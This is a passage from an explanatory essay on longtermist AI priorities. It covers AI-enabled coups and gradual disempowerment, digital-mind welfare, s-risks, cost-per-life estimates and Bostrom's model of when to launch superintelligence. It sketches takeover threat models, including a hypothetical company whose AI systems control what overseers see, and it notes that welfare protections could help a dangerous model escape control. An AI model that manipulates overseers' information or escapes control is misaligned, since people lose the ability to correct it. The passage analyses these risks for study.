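That is about 20 times after one year and about 150 times after two. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio between the two countries would stay constant. The result therefore depends on growth continuing to accelerate, and no economy's growth has yet accelerated at anything like this pace.

Power could also concentrate without an obvious coup. Hadshar imagines a company called Apex AI that wins three of the nine seats on a government council overseeing AI and supplies the council's computer systems. By 2035 its executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to, because their AI systems write most of the proposals and decide what information the other members see. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she described voters who keep electing whoever offers them the most money while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.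 Researchers would struggle to recognise this outcome because many of its early signs, such as lobbying and dependence on a few suppliers, are already common.

### Losing power to nobody in particular

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control even if nobody tries to take it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because these systems need people to function.

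A cup of coffee depends on farmers, drivers and baristas, most of whom work to earn money to spend on things they want. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI did the work instead, most of that income would go elsewhere, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or represented.

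People would probably notice and object, but a firm that insisted on human managers might lose to one that did not. Voters could ask the government to intervene, but by then the firms that had replaced their staff would have more money for lobbying and influencing public opinion. This is a direct reply to Karnofsky's 2016 view that gradual change leaves time to respond, since that time is of little use if people's ability to respond declines along with their economic importance.

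The argument is weaker on how bad the result would be. Kulveit and colleagues allow that people might stay rich through shares, redistribution or a universal basic income while losing their influence over the economy. They still regard this as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends it had chosen. In a harsher version, AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. This would happen only if governments failed to redistribute wealth in a very rich world, which is possible but needs more support than the first part of the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption.

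The remedies differ from those for a coup and may conflict with them. Giving many companies and countries access to advanced AI makes it harder for one group to overpower the rest, but it also preserves the competition that, according to Kulveit and colleagues, pushes everyone to replace people with AI. A single authority could end that competition, but it would then have the power that Hadshar fears. Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes does not prevent either outcome.

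### From one problem to a list

MacAskill and Moorhouse bring these dangers together. They argue that the future does not depend on alignment alone, rejecting the common view that misaligned superintelligence would ruin it and aligned superintelligence would solve every other problem. Even if AI speeds up technology as much as they expect, people and institutions will still think at their usual speed. If history had run ten times as fast, leaders would have had 31 hours to resolve the Cuban Missile Crisis instead of 13 days.

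They use the term *grand challenge* for a development whose handling could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The scale runs from immediate, painless extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is morally motivated and cooperates to bring about the best outcome. Suppose a technology creates a 10% chance that a dictatorship permanently seizes 1% of all resources, and that this destroys 1% of the future's value:

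$$0.10\times 0.01=0.001$$

The technology only just qualifies, although nobody would call a 1% loss an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list includes AI takeover, new weapons, concentration of power, lock-in, digital minds, the ownership of space, competition that rewards recklessness, and damage to public reasoning. It also includes the opportunity to share enormous wealth.

They agree that people should leave some of these problems to future AI, but others need to be dealt with sooner. A group could use fairly advanced AI to seize a country before superintelligence exists, and would then control the superintelligence that might otherwise have helped to remove it. Some agreements are also easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one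 of them had won, it would have no reason to share.

### Does AI now win by definition?

The wider agenda gives people who expect engineers to solve alignment a reason to worry about AI anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that misaligned AI takes over, which is Ord's estimate of the risk from AI, and, if it does not, a 10% chance that people use AI to establish a permanent tyranny. The total risk is then

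$$0.10+0.90\times 0.10=19\%$$

The second 10% is only an illustration. Adding the two risks may also exaggerate the need for extra work, because audits and computer security that stop a rogue AI could also stop a rogue executive. When 80,000 Hours put AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list, it said they might matter even more than AI takeover, but might not be a big additional problem if people dealt with the other problems properly.

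MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition of a grand challenge does not favour AI, since it never mentions AI and an ordinary treaty or weapon could qualify. The problem arises when somebody counts everything on their list as AI risk. The list includes engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, which Ord's table compared with AI as separate risks. If every pandemic counts as an AI problem because AI can speed up biology, pandemics can never rank above AI, whatever the evidence.

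It is fairer to sort the list by the work each danger calls for. Ultraviolet lamps and protective masks work against an engineered disease whether or not AI helped to design it, so they belong to biosecurity. Nobody would check an army's software for secret loyalties if advanced AI didn't exist, so that work belongs under AI risk. By this test, AI-enabled coups, gradual disempowerment and most forms of lock-in count as AI risks, but most of the weapons do not. Space law falls in between, because countries would eventually need it even without AI, which mainly makes it urgent.

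80,000 Hours partly avoids the problem by ranking these dangers separately, so the case for prioritizing extreme power concentration can't rely on misalignment. Hadshar says it is hard to tell how solvable power concentration is because so few people have tried to solve it. She advises most readers to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, since a badly executed plan could backfire.

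## How did digital minds and the quality of the future join the AI agenda?

Digital minds are computer-based minds, including AI systems, that might have experiences or interests that matter morally. Longtermists relied on them long before anyone treated their welfare as a problem to work on. The larger of the two population estimates in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) assumed that people would run on computers, and it exceeded the one for biological humans by a factor of $10^{15}$. Even someone who saw only a one-in-a-million chance that a program could have experiences would expect

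$$10^{-6}\times 10^{15}=10^{9}$$

times as many digital lives as biological ones. Anyone who used the largest numbers was therefore taking a position on the moral status of software.

Bostrom also assumed that these lives would be worth living, which he thought was safe because a civilisation able to settle other stars could surely provide decent conditions. But it might not choose to, and if most of those lives were miserable, the same arithmetic would measure how bad the outcome was.

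### The route through suffering

That possibility brought a second group to AI. The Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, aims to prevent *s-risks*, or risks of astronomical amounts of suffering. In the group's 2016 essay *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Lukas Gloor accepts the usual argument that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably kill everyone and spread into space. But he considers extinction far from the worst outcome, and thinks the best one could hope for from such an AI is that its machinery would feel nothing.

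The machinery might be sentient and could suffer a great deal. An AI could use sentient programs as workers without regard for their welfare. It could simulate the evolution of life on other planets to learn about aliens, repeating millions of years of animal and human pain. Or people who wanted to fill space with happy minds might specify only part of that goal, so that the AI created the minds without making sure they were happy.

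Gloor called AI "the ultimate lever" because other achievements fade as societies change, whereas a superintelligence would protect its goals for as long as it lasted. He also expected most future suffering to come from a few very bad scenarios, much as a few very large wars account for most war deaths. This argument depends on digital minds being able to suffer. Gloor pointed out that many theories of consciousness allow for such minds, and asked the reader to imagine a robot run by an exact copy of someone's brain, pleading that it was conscious. The robot would be hard to dismiss, but an exact copy would plead the same way whether or not it felt anything.

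Others with the same aim were unconvinced. Vinding replied to Gloor paragraph by paragraph in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Jesse Clifton resigned as the institute's executive director in January 2025. He explained in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025) that he no longer believed anyone could tell whether work on s-risks reduces expected suffering or increases it. For example, research that helps AI systems make binding promises might prevent a conflict, or it might make threats more credible. The institute's conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but its board and other staff had not. Its new leaders kept the mission but conceded that the outcomes they hoped to prevent were unlikely in absolute terms.

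The institute's work has since moved closer to mainstream AI safety. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) says it contributed to the first paper on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious more generally. It also studies ways for AI systems to bargain that leave no side worse off than it would otherwise have been. It hoped to raise $400,000 for 2026, about 0.04% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI that year.

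### Claims on resources and votes

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) asked what would happen to people if digital minds arrived and their welfare counted morally. They were especially interested in *super-beneficiaries*, beings far better than humans at turning resources into well-being, and argued that engineers might be able to build them. The philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined a similar creature, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism, which seemed to require sacrificing everyone else to the monster.

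Digital minds could get more welfare than humans from the same resources, partly because they might need less energy. In one example, the energy that keeps a person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds might also be capable of more intense pleasure. Evolution gave humans stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end all chance of having children, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Designers would not have to copy that imbalance. And if welfare consists of getting what one wants, they could build a mind whose only wish, that at least fourteen stars exist, is already satisfied.

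Many philosophers would say that such a mind has gained nothing of value. But Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways a digital mind could have superhuman welfare, and most popular theories of well-being allow at least one of them.

The simplest is copying. A digital population could grow in a few years as much as a human one does in centuries, which would strain institutions that few people think of as utilitarian. Suppose a government pays a basic income of $10,000 a year to 300 million people, at a cost of $3 trillion. If 30 billion digital minds qualify for equal shares, each payment falls to

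$$\frac{\$3\ \text{trillion}}{30.3\ \text{billion}}\approx \$99$$

That might be enough to keep a program running but not to keep a person alive. With one vote each, humans would make up 1% of the electorate and could not change the rule.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the argument conflates two ways of outweighing people. One being might have a stronger claim than any human, or a huge number of beings might have ordinary claims that add up. The distinction matters for the remedies because limits on copying would address the huge number but not a single being with enormous needs. *Digital Minds* allows that the kinds of program that produce consciousness may have little commercial value, in which case companies would have no reason to make billions of them.

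Shulman and Bostrom think that simply favouring humans over digital minds would look uncomfortably like past doctrines of racial supremacy. They prefer rules that people would also accept for themselves. For example, if parents could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably ration births or require a deposit to cover each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, the copies might have to share one vote.

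They also propose giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. To someone who adds up all welfare impartially, this is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. It could also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because the total would be so large. The human share of the $10^{13}$ stars in Bostrom's 2003 estimate would be a billion, or one for every eight people now alive. The difficulty is making the deal last once the digital minds outnumber humans and are more capable.

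### From thought experiment to company policy

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) made the question more practical. It argued that there is a realistic possibility that by about 2035 some AI systems will be *moral patients*, beings that matter for their own sake. It did not claim that this was likely, and its argument did not depend on superintelligence or a distant future.

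They describe two routes. An AI might matter because it is conscious, or because it is *robustly agentic*, meaning roughly that it plans and reasons in pursuit of its own goals. Each route depends on a moral claim, that the capacity is enough to make something matter, and on claims about which computations produce the capacity and whether AI systems will soon perform them. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that consciousness is enough, thinks it 20% likely that a suitable program would be conscious, and gives a 50% chance that somebody will build one in time:

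$$0.9\times 0.2\times 0.5=9\%$$

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a person can doubt that programs are conscious and still be unable to ignore the risk. The second route could raise the total. There is no agreed test for either capacity, which weakens both routes.

Long and colleagues asked AI companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. Kyle Fish, one of the report's main contributors, joined Anthropic in autumn 2024, and Google advertised for a scientist to work on machine consciousness around the same time. In April 2025 Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare. That August it gave two Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, and in November it promised to preserve its released models instead of deleting them on retirement.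 These measures cost little, so they are easy to justify even at a probability as low as 9%, but they are weak evidence of what a company would do if a model's welfare conflicted with profits.

Some funders have taken up the subject too. Longview Philanthropy runs a Digital Minds Fund, and Macroscopic names AI welfare as one of its main interests within AI. 80,000 Hours calls the moral status of digital minds one of the world's top emerging challenges in its introduction to an article by Cody Fenwick. It describes the work as very neglected but warns that there are few jobs and that progress may be hard.

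### Two points or seventy-two

Digital minds are part of the broader question of how good the future would be if humanity survived. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that longtermists have concentrated too much on survival. Let $S$ be the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or AI takeover. Let $F$ be the value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the best it could feasibly achieve. The expected value of the future is then $S\times F$.

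MacAskill's example has $S$ at 80% and $F$ at 10%, close to his own views, which makes the future worth 8% of the best. The gains from solving each problem completely are

$$\text{survival: }(1-0.8)\times 0.1=2\%\qquad\text{flourishing: }0.8\times(1-0.1)=72\%$$

Perfecting the future would therefore do 36 times as much good as guaranteeing survival. Nobody expects to perfect it, but raising $F$ from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the entire risk.

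The result depends heavily on the 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse set a demanding standard, since their "best feasible" future is one that humanity would reach only if things went better than in 99.99% of cases. They also suggest that the value of a future may be the product of many factors. If ten things each go 80% as well as possible, the product is

$$0.8^{10}\approx 11\%$$

whereas the average would still be 80%. Multiplying makes sense if one serious mistake, such as mistreating nearly all digital minds, can spoil everything else. Someone who thinks that good things mostly add up will find much less room for improvement.

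Readers of MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), a forum post introducing the series, mostly objected to the 80% chance of survival. One, who works on alignment full-time, thought that nobody who had examined the problem closely could put the risk of disaster below 10%. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails if catastrophe is very likely, but it still holds when the chance of survival is well below 80%. At a 50% chance, perfecting the future is worth nine times as much as guaranteeing survival, and the two are equally valuable only when the chance falls to 10%.

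Another reader objected that surviving this century is not enough, because humanity could die out in the next. MacAskill replied that later risks reduce the value of both kinds of work equally, so they do not affect the comparison.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds a larger gap in the model, which has no place for futures that are worse than nothing. Suppose nine surviving futures in ten are worth 10% of the best, and the tenth is as bad as the best is good. The average is

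$$0.9\times 0.10-0.1\times 1=-0.01$$

and preventing extinction would do slight harm. This objection weakens the case for survival more than the case for flourishing, since avoiding terrible futures is one way to improve the average. MacAskill agrees that s-risks deserve attention and gives suffering four to ten times the weight of happiness. He still suspects that improving good futures matters more, partly because s-risks are so hard to reduce, and he cites Clifton's resignation as evidence.

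Clifton's doubt also applies to MacAskill's programme. Clifton points out that a space treaty signed now might be worse than one a superintelligence could help write later. MacAskill considers the difficulty of making progress the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that flourishing is about as important a priority as survival. His proposals include preventing AI-enabled coups, giving AI systems good values, and deciding what rights they should have, so even someone who accepts his criticism would still work mainly on AI. Mia Taylor made a similar move in August 2025, when she left her post as research director at the Center on Long-Term Risk for Forethought, the organisation that publishes MacAskill's essays (Taylor 2025, *Summer Update 2025*).

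### Protecting people from AI, and AI from people

Many ways of keeping AI under control would be objectionable if the AI were a moral patient. Developers confine models, deceive them in tests, change their goals and delete them. Stopping all this for the models' sake could make it easier for a dangerous one to escape.

Long and colleagues think it is usually safer to attribute too much moral status to animals than too little, but with AI, both errors are dangerous. People could repeat factory farming on a larger scale if they wrongly deny that AI systems matter, or sacrifice human interests for machines that feel nothing if they wrongly assume those systems do.

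In the discussion of MacAskill's post, one reader recalled his point that giving digital beings rights might protect them from harm but would immediately disempower humans, who would be hopelessly outnumbered. Another answered that a world full of happy digital beings would be good whoever ran it, and quoted the philosopher Peter Singer, who has said he would side with invading aliens if they would be happier on Earth than people are. A third found this chilling. More research on consciousness would not settle their disagreement, because they differ about whether humans may favour their own survival.

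Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold the rights of humans. This would benefit both humans and digital minds if it worked, but a mind's consent means less when somebody has designed it to consent. They answer that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral alternative, and that a well-designed mind need not have suppressed wishes that conflict with those preferences. The proposal would also require much better alignment techniques than anyone has now. Limiting how many possibly conscious systems people create would be simpler. It would reduce the number that people might mistreat and delay the time when humans are a small minority.

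## Is concern for people alive today enough to make AI risk a priority?

Some people work on AI risk without giving much weight to digital minds or anyone else who does not exist yet. Neel Nanda, the researcher whom 80,000 Hours helped into the field, is one of them. In 2022 he argued that most of what effective altruists recommend follows if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and engineered diseases have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda doubts the total view and cares more about people alive now than about people in the distant future, but he said this made no important difference to what he should do. His own estimate of the risk from AI was 10% to 20%.

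Nanda wanted introductions to the subject to leave out most of the moral philosophy, because newcomers will accept only so many strange ideas at once. He wanted them to consider just one, that AI might kill everyone. People who believe that will mostly agree about what to do, whatever they think about future generations, while people who care about future generations but expect AI to be harmless will not.

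The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) was blunter in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*. He told readers under about 50 that misaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know", and saw no need to begin by asking them to care about the year 30,000. He also thought that longtermists rarely disagree in practice with thoughtful people who plan only for the next century, since both want humanity to get safely through the arrival of advanced AI. The journalist Matt Yglesias agreed in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, on Slow Boring, that reducing existential risk seems important even without any grand philosophy.

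Karnofsky is unsure whether creating a happy life is as good as saving one. But in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, he wrote that the risks from AI are so large and neglected that they would deserve attention even if they affected far fewer people than longtermists suppose. Open Philanthropy's 2016 case for funding AI work also rested mainly on what might happen within 20 years.

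### What would a billion dollars buy?

A large danger is a good use of money only if the money reduces it. If spending $C$ dollars lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill $N$ people by $\Delta p$, the expected cost of saving a life is

$$\frac{C}{N\times \Delta p}$$

If spending $1 billion cut the risk of AI killing all eight billion people alive today by 0.1 percentage points, it would save eight million lives in expectation, at $125 each. If it cut the risk by only 0.001 points, it would save 80,000, at $12,500 each.

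At either $125 or $12,500 per life, AI safety would save lives for far less than the $1 million or more that, by Todd's account, the governments of rich countries will pay to save one. But GiveWell's best charities save a life for about $3,000. AI safety would be 24 times as cost-effective as those charities at $125 per life, and about a quarter as cost-effective at $12,500. The two would be equal if spending $1 billion on AI safety cut the risk by about 0.004 percentage points, and nobody knows whether it would cut the risk by more or less than that.

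Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a deliberately cautious estimate. There were then 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so immediate extinction would cost them about 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in all. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and supposed that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of one year's risk. With those figures, the cost is

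$$\frac{\$1\ \text{billion}}{0.0001\times 0.01\times 247\ \text{billion years}}\approx \$4{,}000\ \text{per year of life}$$

When Lewis allowed for uncertainty in each number, the average cost came to $9,200 per year of life, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. That is good value by the standards of Britain's National Health Service and many US agencies, which will spend over $30,000 on an extra year of healthy life. But saving a child's life for $3,000 costs only $50 per year if the child lives another 60 years. Lewis concluded that someone with a person-affecting view should regard reducing extinction risk as a good buy, though probably not the best one.

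A reader of his post was far more hopeful about AI in particular. They supposed a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years and thought $1 billion of research might remove a hundredth of that risk, which gives the $125 figure.

Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tested Nanda's and Alexander's claims. For AI, he used Ord's 10% risk and an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would reduce that risk by 1%. He guessed that the spending would have to last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion, and arrived at $375 per life saved.

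The table below compares the assumptions, each with eight billion people at stake. Greaves and colleagues gave their amounts in pounds, which the table treats as dollars, and Lewis's estimate covers every extinction risk.

| Who made the assumption | Cut in risk per $1 billion, in percentage points | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's reader | 0.1 | $125 |
| Lifland | 0.03 | $375 |
| Greaves and colleagues | 0.001 | $12,500 |
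| Lewis | 0.0001 | $125,000 |

The highest cost estimate is a thousand times the lowest, GiveWell's $3,000 lies between them, and no trial can show which is right. Lifland also used a range of $125 to $1,250 per life for existential risks in general, taken from a proposal for a new fund. One reader objected that this range was a target for what the fund should pay, not evidence that projects that cost-effective existed. The person who wrote the proposal said the numbers came from "an afternoon of relatively clear thinking" and a few more days of less careful thought.

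Counting lives rather than years of life also makes AI safety look a little better than it should. Mosquito nets mostly save young children, who have about twice as many years ahead of them as the average person. A catastrophe late in the century would also kill many people who are not yet born, and someone concerned only with the present generation would not count them. This second adjustment is smaller if the danger from AI comes soon, because most people alive now would still be alive then.

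### A case for taxpayers

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, addressed his argument to governments. In *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an interview for 80,000 Hours, he started from the $4 million that some US agencies will spend to save one American. At that price, the death of every American would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion. If the risk of extinction this century is 1 in 6, as Ord estimates, removing a hundredth of it is worth

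$$\$1{,}300\ \text{trillion}\times\tfrac{1}{6}\times 0.01\approx \$2.2\ \text{trillion}$$

even if nobody outside the United States counts, and nobody in the future either. Shulman thought the work would probably cost less than a thousandth of that.

Shulman and Thornley work out a more careful version in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which considers catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. Combining Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war gives a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. For an average American, that means about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

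They then propose a decade of spending on all three dangers, costing less than $400 billion, and suppose that it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley calculate the benefit in three steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 of 330 million people.
2. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
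3. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate in the official guidance, leaves $646 billion.

About $510 billion of this would go to Americans already alive, so the programme's benefits would exceed its costs even without counting foreigners or future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

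They regard even 0.1 percentage points as cautious, but they support that figure only by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like this one and agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Few people have any basis for judging that, though the conclusion still holds if the true figure is about two-thirds as large.

The same programme would be a poor use of a donor's money. Reducing the chance of losing five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million expected lives worldwide, so at $400 billion the programme would cost $80,000 per life. Even with a reduction of 0.5 points, each life would cost $16,000, over five times GiveWell's figure. A project can therefore be an obvious choice for the US government, which values an American life at millions of dollars, and still be the wrong choice for a donor with $3,000 to give. Some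 parts of the programme would be much cheaper than the average, though, and a donor could fund those.

Shulman and Thornley's argument also doesn't give individuals a selfish reason to do the work. They point out that nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world, but anyone who works towards it bears much of the burden and gets only a small share of the benefit. This imbalance is a familiar reason for governments to step in.

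Most public and legislative argument about AI in 2026 doesn't mention future generations, as Alexander and Shulman would have wished. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists signed a letter, which Todd quotes, ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### Is it the best use of the next dollar?

Lifland's $375 was lower than the $4,500 he used for GiveWell's charities, but he did not think the difference was decisive. His figures were so uncertain that he treated estimates as roughly equal even when they differed by a factor of ten or a hundred. He also put animal welfare at about $450 for the equivalent of one human life, so a donor who cared only about the present might do just as well by helping chickens. The $450 figure depends on how much a chicken matters compared with a person. One reader who gives chickens twice the moral weight of humans had estimated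 that campaigns to improve chickens' lives were 10,000 times as effective as GiveWell's fund.

Todd, commenting on Lifland's post, thought diminishing returns would change the answer. The first billion dollars spent on existential risk might do a great deal of good, but he expected the world to spend tens of billions or more over the next few decades, and a new donation adds to the end of that sum. He guessed that returns there would be 10 to 100 times lower. Applied to the most hopeful figure in the table, that gives

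$$\$125\times 10=\$1{,}250\qquad\text{to}\qquad \$125\times 100=\$12{,}500$$

per life, with GiveWell's $3,000 in between. Todd made this point in 2022. AI safety funders now expect to give about $1.85 billion in a single year, so the cheap first billion has gone, although researchers have better systems to study than they did then.

Funders had similar doubts. Dustin Moskovitz said that beating global health by only 4 to 20 times, without counting future people, did not seem like a "slam dunk" argument. Luke Muehlhauser thought that the projects available to fund would reduce AI risk substantially less than Lifland had assumed. Neither thought that the lives of people now alive made the case overwhelming, but both have since helped direct far more money to AI, so they evidently did not see this as a reason to stay away.

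### Nanda's readers reply

Readers of Nanda's post raised the same measurement problem. One said that a 1% risk is a reason to act only if somebody has a good plan for reducing it, and that many specialists think careless work on AI or biology could make things worse. Another supposed that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost $100 billion. That works out to $12,500 for each living person saved, and at that price the reader saw no clear reason to leave an ordinary job and stop donating to global health. Others, who had thought about it for longer but were still guessing, answered that $10 billion or less would be enough, which would bring the cost per life saved below GiveWell's.

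Nanda replied that careers are different from donations. Money is hard to turn into useful research, so someone who can do the research may achieve more by doing it than by earning a salary elsewhere and giving it away. He conceded that his own donations might do more good in GiveWell's fund than in one for the long-term future. This division is sensible, but it applies to people with an unusual aptitude for the work and gives everyone else little reason to put AI first.

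A later reader used arithmetic like Nanda's to argue against pausing AI development. If AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and a ten-year pause would halve that chance, the pause would save an expected 1% of the people now alive, or about 80 million. But roughly 68 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would have cured them, about 680 million people would die because of the pause.

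That assumes AI would prevent nearly every death as soon as it arrived. If it prevented only one death in ten during those years, the delay would result in 68 million deaths and the pause would do slightly more good than harm. Nanda agreed that long pauses look much worse to someone who isn't a longtermist, but added that most safety work, including his own research on how models work internally, doesn't delay anything.

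MacAskill had worried about this kind of disagreement. In his reply to Alexander, he warned that people who learn how powerful AI could be, but don't care about the long run, might try to speed it up in the hope of living for ever. He also thought that any agreement between longtermists and everyone else was fragile. If AI progress slowed and the danger receded, people who had joined to save their own generation would have no reason to stay. AI progress has sped up so far, so this second concern has not been tested.

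### How much future is enough?

Many of the calculations for living people are so close that even modest concern for later generations can change the result. At $12,500 for each living person saved, AI safety costs about four times as much per life saved as GiveWell's charities. The two become equally cost-effective if all future generations together count for a little over three times as much as everyone now alive, far less than Greaves and colleagues' population estimate would imply. In Thorstad's pessimistic model, with a 1 in 6 risk of extinction every century, the centuries after this one are worth about five times as much as this one, which is just enough. It would not be enough at Lewis's $125,000, which requires a future worth about 40 times the present.

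Todd gave a stricter threshold. He thought making existential risk the top priority probably requires valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one. He considered this well short of strong longtermism, and noted that future generations already matter to some extent in ordinary morality.

Alexander's answer to Lifland supports the same conclusion. He doubted that anyone reasons from such rough numbers, and observed that effective altruists at the time spent more on global health than on AI and animal welfare combined. He said that what longtermism he had came down to a feeling that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with billions of deaths. Lifland replied that Alexander's original post had left this out. He thought that if this feeling is a large part of why someone wants others to work on AI, honesty requires telling them before they change careers.

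## What changes if longtermist premises are dropped?

People who work on AI risk to protect everyone alive today, as Nanda does, can agree with longtermists about nearly all daily work. They are likely to disagree about how long to wait for superintelligence. If it could cure most diseases, each year of caution would mean deaths it could have prevented, and whether later generations count determines how long a wait is justified.

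### The other half of *Astronomical Waste*

Bostrom's 2003 paper is best known for advising people who hold the total view to put safety far ahead of speed, but Bostrom also considered what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. On that view, extinction is bad because it cuts short existing lives. He put the loss at about 40 years for each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years, and thought this comparable to the toll of poverty, hunger and disease. Existential risk would then be a "very important but not completely dominating concern", and someone better placed to fight malaria might reasonably do that instead.

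Even if only people alive today count, the stakes could be enormous if some of them live to enjoy what advanced technology makes possible. Bostrom thought it rash to put the chance of that below 1%, given how badly people forecast technology. He was less sure how much they would gain, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people with far less money, and a share of a galaxy might likewise add little to anyone's life. But if technology could extend lives and expand minds indefinitely, and those gains did not lose their value, even a 1% chance of them would be enormously valuable.

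On the total view, humanity only has to survive and settle the stars. On the person-affecting view, people alive today also have to survive, and they could die of old age as well as in an extinction event. They therefore have a reason to want technology sooner, which they must weigh against the danger of rushing it.

### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly eight billion:

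$$\frac{60\ \text{million}}{8\ \text{billion}}=0.75\%$$

Suppose a safe superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths and an unsafe one would kill everyone. Waiting a year then breaks even in lives if it reduces the risk of killing everyone by about 0.75 percentage points. The break-even reduction is slightly smaller when the risk is high, because an early launch saves people only if it goes well. At a risk of 20%, it is 0.6 points.

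On the total view, if civilisation could last a billion years, cutting AI risk by about one in a billion would justify the same delay. But McAleese notes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) that waiting also prolongs exposure to the other dangers. Ord estimates these at about 7% per century, or 0.07% a year. A longtermist who accepts these estimates should therefore want each year of waiting to cut AI risk by at least 0.07 percentage points. That is still only about a tenth of the cut needed for people alive today to benefit from the delay.

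Counting lives also hides how long they last. If superintelligence cured diseases but did not stop ageing, the people who die in a typical year, many of them old, might gain ten years each, or 600 million years in total. Killing everyone would cost eight billion people about 40 years each, or 320 billion. The break-even cut falls to

$$\frac{600\ \text{million}}{320\ \text{billion}}\approx 0.19\ \text{percentage points}$$

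If the treatments restored youth, an 85-year-old would gain about as much as a 25-year-old, and counting lives would be a better guide.

### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom returned to the question 23 years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence with risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence either kills everyone at once or gives them all the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if the risk $x$ satisfies

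$$(1-x)\times 1400>40,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x<97\%$$

If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

These figures compare launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before the launch and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one. Let $p_0$ be the risk of launching today, and let safety work shrink that risk at rate $r$. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes at time $t$, are

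$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The fraction on the left is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Bostrom's solution implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

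If people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches 40 remaining years of life, and the risk from AI shrinks by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile only while that risk is above about 19%. Under these assumptions, people should wait eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and not at all if it starts at 5%.

Bostrom then adds complications. In this table the risk always shrinks by 10% a year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

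| Assumption added | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount future years by 3% | launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | launch now | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

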